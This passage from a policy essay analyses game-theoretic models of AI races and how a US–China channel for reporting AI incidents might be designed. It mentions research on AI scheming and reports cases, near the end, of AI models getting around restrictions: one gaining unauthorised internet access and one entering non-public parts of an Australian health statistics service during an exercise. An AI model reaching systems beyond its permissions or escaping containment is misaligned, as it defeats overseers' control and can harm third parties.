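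The paper's other main result is that disclosing results selectively to make a warning look more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence. Suppose a laboratory tests whether its AI deceives its operators. Each test raises an alarm 60% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. The rival initially believes there is a 10% chance that the danger is real.

| What the laboratory shows | What the rival assumes | Rival's belief in the danger |
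|---|---|---|
| Three alarms | These were the only three tests | 75% |
| Three alarms | The laboratory ran ten tests and picked these | 25% |
| All ten tests, with three alarms | Nothing is missing | 2% |
| All ten tests, with six alarms | Nothing is missing | 84% |

A laboratory with three alarms in ten tests can make a negligible danger look serious by leaving out the other seven results. Once the rival expects this, the same three alarms no longer raise its belief in the danger above 60%, the level at which it would act alone. This harms a laboratory that really ran only three tests, because it can't prove there were no others. A laboratory with six alarms in ten tests does much better by showing all its results.

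This is another reason for states to agree in advance on which records to keep, since B could then notice if A left out the reassuring part of a log.

The ICML paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. One reason is that the risk of exposure deters exaggeration, much as the risk of detection deters concealment in the inspection games.

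This condition raises a problem when combined with the findings of Emery-Xu and colleagues. A rival can repeat a test most easily if its own AI is about as advanced as the one tested, so the rival best able to check a warning may also be in a close race. If so, the warnings B is most likely to believe are also the most likely to make both sides cut safety.

A might get around this by giving B the test instead of the result. B could then check its own system for the same flaw without seeing A's system. But the test would not reveal the flaw if B's AI was not yet capable enough to show it, and B would learn something from the test about what A had built.

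The ICML paper also assesses whether current early warning systems are strategy-proof, meaning that nobody can gain by manipulating them. It offers a simplified way to score warnings, based on a published safety case for AI scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, and scheming means that an AI secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Two governments could use this scoring method as a common scale, but B could not tell from a score whether A had entered all the evidence.

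Even an accident that everybody believes happened may not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that many people expect to lead to cooperation. In its model, competitors who see one may raise their estimate of how much damage AI could do, but the winner still takes nearly everything, so the pressure to be first hardly changes.

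An accident can even speed up the race if each side trusts its own AI more than its rival's. Suppose A gives its own AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and B's AI a 20% chance. A then believes that finishing first lowers its expected damage by a tenth of D, the damage a catastrophe would cause. If an accident doubles A's estimate of D, this reason to hurry doubles too. The paper predicts that a warning shot will work only if it is severe enough to change the payoffs, for example through legal liability or rules for sharing the winner's profits. Two rival states have no regulator that could impose such measures on them.

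### Agreeing on a pace when progress is hidden

The races above end when somebody wins. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask instead whether two firms can keep to a safe speed. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 to 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. "Pacing" means advancing together at speed g.

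Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous racing is:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep pacing forever, because either would gain by racing.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both pacing and racing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, but a plan to race whatever happens is not.

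With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. In the middle range both firms would prefer to pace, but a firm that slows down alone just gives up its lead.

Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Suppose each firm sees its rival's capability only when the rival deploys it, after a lag L. A firm can then race in secret during the lag and gain a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival starts racing when it finds out. The table shows the longest lag at which pacing can be sustained, using the same values, a discount rate of 3 and a constant danger once capability passes safety. One unit of time is the time a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability.

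| Danger of racing (λ) | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | None |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any |

The firms can tolerate more secrecy when racing is more dangerous, because a firm that cheats is exposed to the danger it creates. But racing is also an equilibrium for every lag.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, follow their internal research. They think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Their model covers hidden capabilities but not accidents, though an accident could matter in it. If an undeployed system fails and A reports the failure, B learns of A's internal progress earlier. This would do A little harm if it had kept to the agreed pace, but if it had been racing in secret, the report would reveal that too,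 and A could expect B to start racing. States that break a pacing agreement therefore have the most reason to hide their accidents.

More transparency is not always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can each stop racing permanently but notice the other's stop only after a random delay. Each firm also suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. Every equilibrium ends in disaster if trust is low, but two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever if trust is high.

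At intermediate levels of trust, immediate stopping and endless racing can both be equilibria. Faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm becomes more willing to wait until it sees the other stop, which destroys the equilibrium in which both stop immediately. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium. If this carries over to states, a monitoring scheme only slightly better than the old one could lead each side to wait for the other to stop.

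Sharing discoveries has a different effect from observing who is ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts. In an assumed scenario, not a forecast, they take 18 months when they race and would take 69 months under a common rule. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, they would slow to the 69-month pace, because none could get ahead. Safety audits alone would not slow them, because each would still gain as much from speeding up.

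A detailed accident report is a small step toward such publication, because it gives B some of what A has learned. But the effect depends on everyone publishing. If only A reports, B catches up and keeps its own discoveries secret.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), a RAND paper, models the United States and China directly. In a single round, cooperation brings the highest growth, but each state prefers to sabotage the other. Powerful new weapons, repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike make the competition worse, while shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation. None of the variants that RAND lists depends on private information, so they offer little guidance about disclosure.

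### What a model of AI accidents would need

None of these models centers on an accident that has already happened and that one side can reveal.

| Model | Players | What one side may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Teams | Capabilities |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | States | Capabilities |
| *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* | Laboratories | The rival's evidence of danger |
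| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Firms | Capabilities before deployment |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Firms | Whether the rival has stopped, and whether it ever would |

A model of disclosure between states would first need an accident after which the race continues. In most of these models a disaster ends everything, so nobody is left to warn. The model would also have to link the accident's severity, s, to capability, because a more advanced system can fail in more serious ways. B would then learn about both severity and capability from one report.

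B would also need to make two decisions after a report, one about precautions and one about the race. In the earlier model of warnings that leak information, A warns if the harm it averts, h, exceeds s + w, where w is A's loss from the leak. Here w would depend on how close the race is. In the example with a leader at 1.2, the leader loses 0.52 from revealing both capabilities if the rival is at 1.1, but gains 0.37 if the rival is at 0.3. Suppose winning the race is worth as much as avoiding the worst accident. A would then send a warning with h = 0.5 and s = 0.3 if the race was lopsided, and withhold it if the race was close. But A may not know how close the race is until B has replied.

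The chance that B's system has the same flaw matters too. If the two systems are similar, B benefits more from the warning and can check it more easily. If they differ, B may see the warning as an attempt to slow it down.

AI accidents often happen inside companies, so "A" is two players, a company and its government. The company has to tell the government before the government can tell B, and it may fear regulators or competitors more than it fears B. If the company reports half of its serious accidents and the government passes on half of those, B learns of a quarter of them. A heavier penalty on the government for silence would not reveal the accidents the company never reported, unless it led the government to inspect its own companies.

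## The US–China channel for AI incidents and its design (2026)

On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng that their governments alert each other to AI incidents that could threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The proposal left out American controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Later that week, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel.

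### What the two governments announced

Each government published its own short account. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) quote the White House fact sheet. The Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the foreign ministry. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

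| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | AI-related risks and benefits |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "communication channel for AI-related incidents" |

The one-page Chinese statement also said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026)). An accident involving a military AI system could therefore fall under either the AI channel or the military one.

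The two governments disagree about where such talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." At a press conference on September 28, a reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the arrangement followed the narrower American approach. Guo replied that China was willing to keep talking to the United States, but that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI (Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026)).

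In a speech on November 10, Bessent described a direct channel for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He said he expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. He added that American and Chinese interests "will not always coincide" (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

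Neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report, or what either side should do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out these gaps on November 17, when the governments had not yet announced a date for the November meeting.

It is unclear whether that meeting took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more coordination against AI's security risks and said that AI must stay under human control, while Trump called for cooperation on superintelligence (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve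 humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither account mentions the incident channel or a separate session on AI. This agreement is broader than the one Xi made with President Biden in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it doesn't require anyone to report an accident.

### What outside experts propose

Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, recommends named contact points, an agreed classification of incidents and emergency procedures. Sun told Lim and Kok that the two countries don't need to trust each other first, because the channel is based on vulnerabilities they share. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that the two countries need common criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond. Otherwise one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings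 Institution suggests starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information.

*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, emphasizes regular contact before anything goes wrong. In 1999, for example, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. In May 2024 the two governments held talks on AI in Geneva, but the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials (Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). The Geneva channel did not survive the change of government in Washington, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes mainly to how the channel was staffed.

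Most of this advice concerns whether a warning would reach somebody who understands it, while the game-theoretic models address whether a government would send one at all. None of the models describes this channel, so the recommendations that follow are inferences.

### Which incidents to report

If the rule covers incidents that "could threaten national security", the state that had the accident decides whether the rule applies, as under the 1971 nuclear agreement. It can then evade the rule by judging the risk to be small.

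A rule based on events would be harder to evade. It might cover any case where a model reaches a network it was not supposed to, or where a laboratory halts a training run for safety reasons. Laboratory records would show whether such an event happened, so an inspector or a court could check later.

The models disagree about how many incidents the rule should cover. Suppose nine incidents in ten are minor, with a severity of 0.1, and the tenth is grave, with a severity of 0.8. If A reports only grave incidents, B reads every notice as 0.8. If A reports all of them and the first notice gives no details, B expects a severity of

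0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17.

A risks much less by sending the second kind of notice, but B has less reason to act on it. If precautions lower B's payoff by 0.2 and prevent harm equal to the incident's severity, B will ignore the notice even when the incident is severe.

A could avoid this problem by stating in the first notice whether B needs to take precautions. That would reveal something about incidents that threaten B, but a fault that weakened only A would still look like an ordinary one.

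### What to put in the notice

Unraveling is a reason for A to send evidence that B can check. The research on AI warnings is a reason to send complete test results, since B will otherwise suspect that A picked the alarming ones. In the first hours A may have no evidence to send. Its first notice is then cheap talk, and B will believe it mainly because admitting an accident hurts A. A can send the evidence in a second report.

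Most of that evidence will be computer logs that A's own companies wrote and could alter. Using a standard cryptographic technique, A's laboratories could compute a short digital fingerprint of their safety logs each day and send it to B. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but if A later hands over a log, B can confirm that nobody has changed it since that day. This would stop a government from editing the record after an accident, when it has the most reason to, but it would not stop a laboratory from writing a false log in the first place.

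More evidence also leaks more information, and the models of costly disclosure predict that A will stay silent if the leak is too damaging. Chan's suggestion fits these models, because B usually needs to know what to protect, but not how the failed system was designed. But if A omits details only when they are embarrassing, B will treat every omission as bad news. The two governments would do better to agree in advance on a reporting form that omits the same details every time.

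Some people object to any safety talks because the talks give each side insight into the other's vulnerabilities. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent expects could do this. If a government shares a list of its tests, its rival learns which failures the government looks for. The rival could then try to cause a failure that is missing from the list, which the government may not notice. Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control supports the objection, because monitoring can reveal so much that a state loses more from the disclosure than it gains from the agreement.

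The objection is weaker for flaws that a rival can find without help. Several leading Chinese companies let anyone download their models. American researchers can already test these models, so China would give away little by reporting a flaw in one. American companies keep their strongest models on their own servers, so Washington would give away more. The two sides could begin with tests that both can run on openly available models, since these tests would reveal nothing about their secret models.

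### Whether to tell the rival alone

The planned channel allows private notices, which suit Farrell and Gibbons's subversion case, in which A fears the reaction at home more than its rival's. But A has to consider the chance that B will publish what it hears. If that chance is ℓ and publication would lower A's payoff by p, A sends the warning when

h > s + w + ℓp,

where h is again the harm averted and w the leak. With h = 0.5, s = 0.2, w = 0.1 and p = 0.4, A warns B only if the chance of publication is below one half. B could also keep the notice secret and threaten to publish it later, during a dispute over something else.

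A public notice removes that threat. It can also be more credible, because A may not want to mislead its own citizens or allies. If a faulty AI system is spreading across the internet, other countries need the warning as well as B. But publicity can weaken other states' respect for the rules, as Carnegie and Carson argue about hidden nuclear programs.

One compromise would be for A to tell B privately at once and publish a summary after a fixed period. A would know from the start when the news would come out, and B would have little to gain by leaking it. This only works for incidents that A would be willing to publish eventually. For the others, B can only promise confidentiality, and A has to decide whether to believe it.

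### Two kinds of better detection

Better detection makes A report more in the inspection games, but in Malani and Laxminarayan's model of disease outbreaks, a more accurate test can make a government report less. The results are compatible because they concern different instruments.

| What improves | What changes for A |
|---|---|
| B's chance of discovering an accident that A hid | Silence becomes riskier |
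| The accuracy of A's own tests | A's reports alarm B more, and A's silence reassures B more |

Both can improve together. In the earlier outbreak example with the better test, reporting a positive result brought a net loss of about 1.7 (sanctions of 18.2 less help worth 16.5), and silence a loss of only 0.3. Now suppose that B has a chance d of discovering a hidden positive result and then imposes the full 18.2 without offering help. Countries report everything if

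(1 − d) × 0.3 + d × 18.2 ≥ 1.7,

which means that d is about 8% or more. So a small chance of discovery undoes the harm from the better test, even with no extra penalty for concealment.

Exchanging testing methods is therefore the part of the AI channel most likely to backfire. The governments should combine it with better detection from outside or with help for states that report incidents.

Outside detection is easy for some AI accidents and nearly impossible for others. If an American model breaks into a Chinese server, the server's owner may notice without any access to American laboratories, but nobody outside will see a model misbehave in a sealed test environment. China could raise d for the first kind of accident by improving its own network monitoring, without any agreement. Raising it for the second would take inspectors or an independent body with access to the laboratories. American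 opposition to global governance makes such a body unlikely for now.

### How to respond to an honest report

If B imposes heavy restrictions on a state that reports an accident, other reports will stop. Under the inspection condition, each 0.1 increase in restrictions after an honest report requires the penalty for silence to rise by 0.4 when d = 0.2 and by 0.9 when d = 0.1.

A promise of leniency from B isn't enough, because B may want to restrict A's trade once it has the report. Suppose a report of a serious accident is worth 1 to B, and B can gain another 0.3 by using it to justify trade restrictions. If B does this once, A hides every later accident and B discovers only a fifth of them, each worth 1.3. B then gets an average of 0.26 per accident, which is 0.74 less than the 1 it would get if A kept reporting.

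With one serious accident every ten years, the next one is a long way off.

| What B would lose in future reports | Value today at δ = 0.9 | Value today at δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious accidents only | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Serious accidents, plus one minor report a year worth a tenth as much | 1.06 | 0.39 |

B stays lenient if the loss is larger than 0.3. A patient B will stay lenient just to keep receiving reports of rare accidents, but an impatient B will do so only if it also receives reports of minor incidents, because it would lose those immediately if it stopped being lenient. This is an argument for making the channel cover small incidents as well as large ones.

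Conditions for the real channel are unfavorable. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. A Chinese official deciding whether to report that a powerful model had escaped control would have to consider whether the news would bring more restrictions. Leaving chip controls out of the alert proposal probably made agreement easier, but also left the United States free to tighten them after a Chinese report.

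The governments could separate protective measures from punitive ones. After an honest report from A, B might block network traffic from the affected systems until A had fixed the fault, but it would agree not to cite the report as grounds for trade restrictions. B could still find another pretext, so A would have to judge the promise by how B treated the first few reports.

### How to respond to a hidden accident

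B needs some way to respond when it discovers a concealment, or the duty to report has little force. But B will sometimes be wrong, which is why a permanent break is a poor response in the cartel models. The risk of error is considerable for AI because investigators often struggle to tell whether an intrusion came from a government, a criminal group or a model acting without instructions.

If B sees something suspicious, it could first ask through the channel whether A had an incident at a certain time, and A would have to answer within a day. An honest A could then correct a false alarm before any penalty begins, while a dishonest A would have to tell a specific lie, which hurts it more if B later learns the truth. However, asking also shows A what B's sensors can detect.

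The rules should also penalize a late report less than a discovered concealment, but the right difference is hard to choose. Suppose A has hidden an accident with s = 0.2, the penalty for a discovered concealment is 1, and the remaining chance of discovery is 0.2. A's expected loss from continued silence is 0.2 × (0.2 + 1) = 0.24. If A reports, it loses 0.2 plus the penalty for a late report, so it will report only if that penalty is below 0.04, which is close to an amnesty. But if A expects an amnesty whenever it reports, it has little reason to report on time.

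If a question from B or a news story raises the chance of discovery to 0.8, A's expected loss from staying silent is 0.96, and A will report the accident if the penalty for reporting late is below 0.76. A late penalty of 0.3, for example, would therefore lead A to report accidents that others were about to uncover, but the best-hidden ones would stay secret.

The models differ on whether the penalty should benefit B, since a payment to B encourages it to monitor in the inspection games but leads to more concealment in Dye's model. Canceling a round of talks avoids the added concealment because B gains nothing from the cancellation, but it is a weak penalty, particularly if the talks were achieving little.

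### What to send when nothing has happened

Regular messages keep the channel working and help each side recognize what is normal. They matter more here than in most of the models because the Geneva channel ended when the officials who ran it left. A weekly test message, a joint exercise twice a year and a list of deputies would at least show when the other side had stopped answering.

Missile launches are good subjects for routine notices because radars can confirm them. AI offers fewer such events. Notices of large training runs would resemble launch notices most closely, but a rival can't easily confirm them, and the race models warn that revealing how close the two sides are may lead both to cut safety. Some safer subjects are:

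- planned security tests that will send unusual traffic across borders,
- outages of AI services that people in the other country use,
- changes in which office handles incidents.

Such notices would prove little about a government's honesty after a serious accident, but they would reduce false alarms.

### An American example

In September 2026, while the two governments were negotiating the channel, OpenAI had an incident that the channel might cover. One of the company's research models gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It described the incident in a November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*. The pause began the day Bessent presented his proposal in New York and ended after Xi had gone home. If Washington knew about the incident during those eleven days, it had to decide whether to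 tell Beijing.

The incident might not have qualified, because a model with limited internet access might threaten national security or do nothing of interest. It would have qualified on two grounds under a rule based on events, because the model reached a network it was not supposed to reach and the laboratory halted its work for safety reasons.

The main benefit of a warning would have been to keep China from mistaking the model's activity for an American attack. Say that there was a 1% chance that the model had touched a Chinese network, a one-in-ten chance that China would then have seen an attack, and a loss to the United States of 100 from the crisis that followed. The expected harm is

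0.01 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.1.

If embarrassment and leaked information would have lowered the American payoff by 0.3, Washington would have kept quiet. It would have warned Beijing if the chance of contact with a Chinese network had been above 3%. So the decision depends on what the AI model did with its access, which OpenAI would have needed time to establish.

If the United States had reported an accident of its own in the week it asked China to do the same, it would also have given Beijing some reason to take the proposal seriously and a precedent to follow. The warning might have prompted Chinese laboratories to check their containment, which would help the United States if an escaped Chinese model could do harm there.

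The losses from disclosure would have come mostly from the AI race with China. Beijing would have learned that a leading American laboratory had stopped work on its strongest models, that one of them could get around its restrictions, and perhaps how it did so. Intruders could have used knowledge of the method. News of the pause was worth less, because China could not have gained much ground in eleven days. Disclosure also carried a diplomatic risk, since China could have used the admission at the summit to argue that American companies were the main danger.

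| | Notice during the pause | Notice after OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Beijing as a warning | Possibly high | Almost none |
| Information leaked | The pause, the model's abilities, perhaps the weak point | Only what OpenAI left out |
| Evidence of American honesty | Fairly strong, because Beijing might not have found out | Weak |

OpenAI's public account changes Washington's choice about whether to tell Beijing of an accident, because it makes Beijing nearly certain to find out. If American companies regularly publish their accidents, the American government can only delay that discovery by staying silent. When Washington expects a company to publish, it could tell Beijing shortly beforehand and lose almost nothing, but doing so would show little about whether it would disclose an accident it could keep secret.

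OpenAI's account is weaker evidence than a government report with logs attached, because OpenAI chose what to include and has customers and investors to reassure. A skeptical reader in Beijing would take "limited" access to mean as much access as the word allows. The pause is stronger evidence than the description, because a company in a close race loses something by stopping its best models for eleven days. It suggests that OpenAI took the incident seriously, which may reassure Beijing about the company's caution but also make it more worried about the incident.

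Public accounts of American incidents also give China less reason to report its own accidents. If Beijing can read company statements, it gets much of what it would learn through the channel without giving anything in return. Washington might have to offer something else, such as earlier notice or technical detail that the companies do not publish.

Another OpenAI incident shows where the channel would be most useful. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If the service had been Chinese, the chance of contact with a Chinese network would have been 100%, and the expected harm would have been 10 instead of 0.1, with the other numbers unchanged. Chinese investigators might have traced the intrusion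 to an American company within hours. The US government would then have had a strong reason to explain the incident first, but it could have done so only if OpenAI had told it. Lim and Kok point out that the proposed system does not yet involve the companies.
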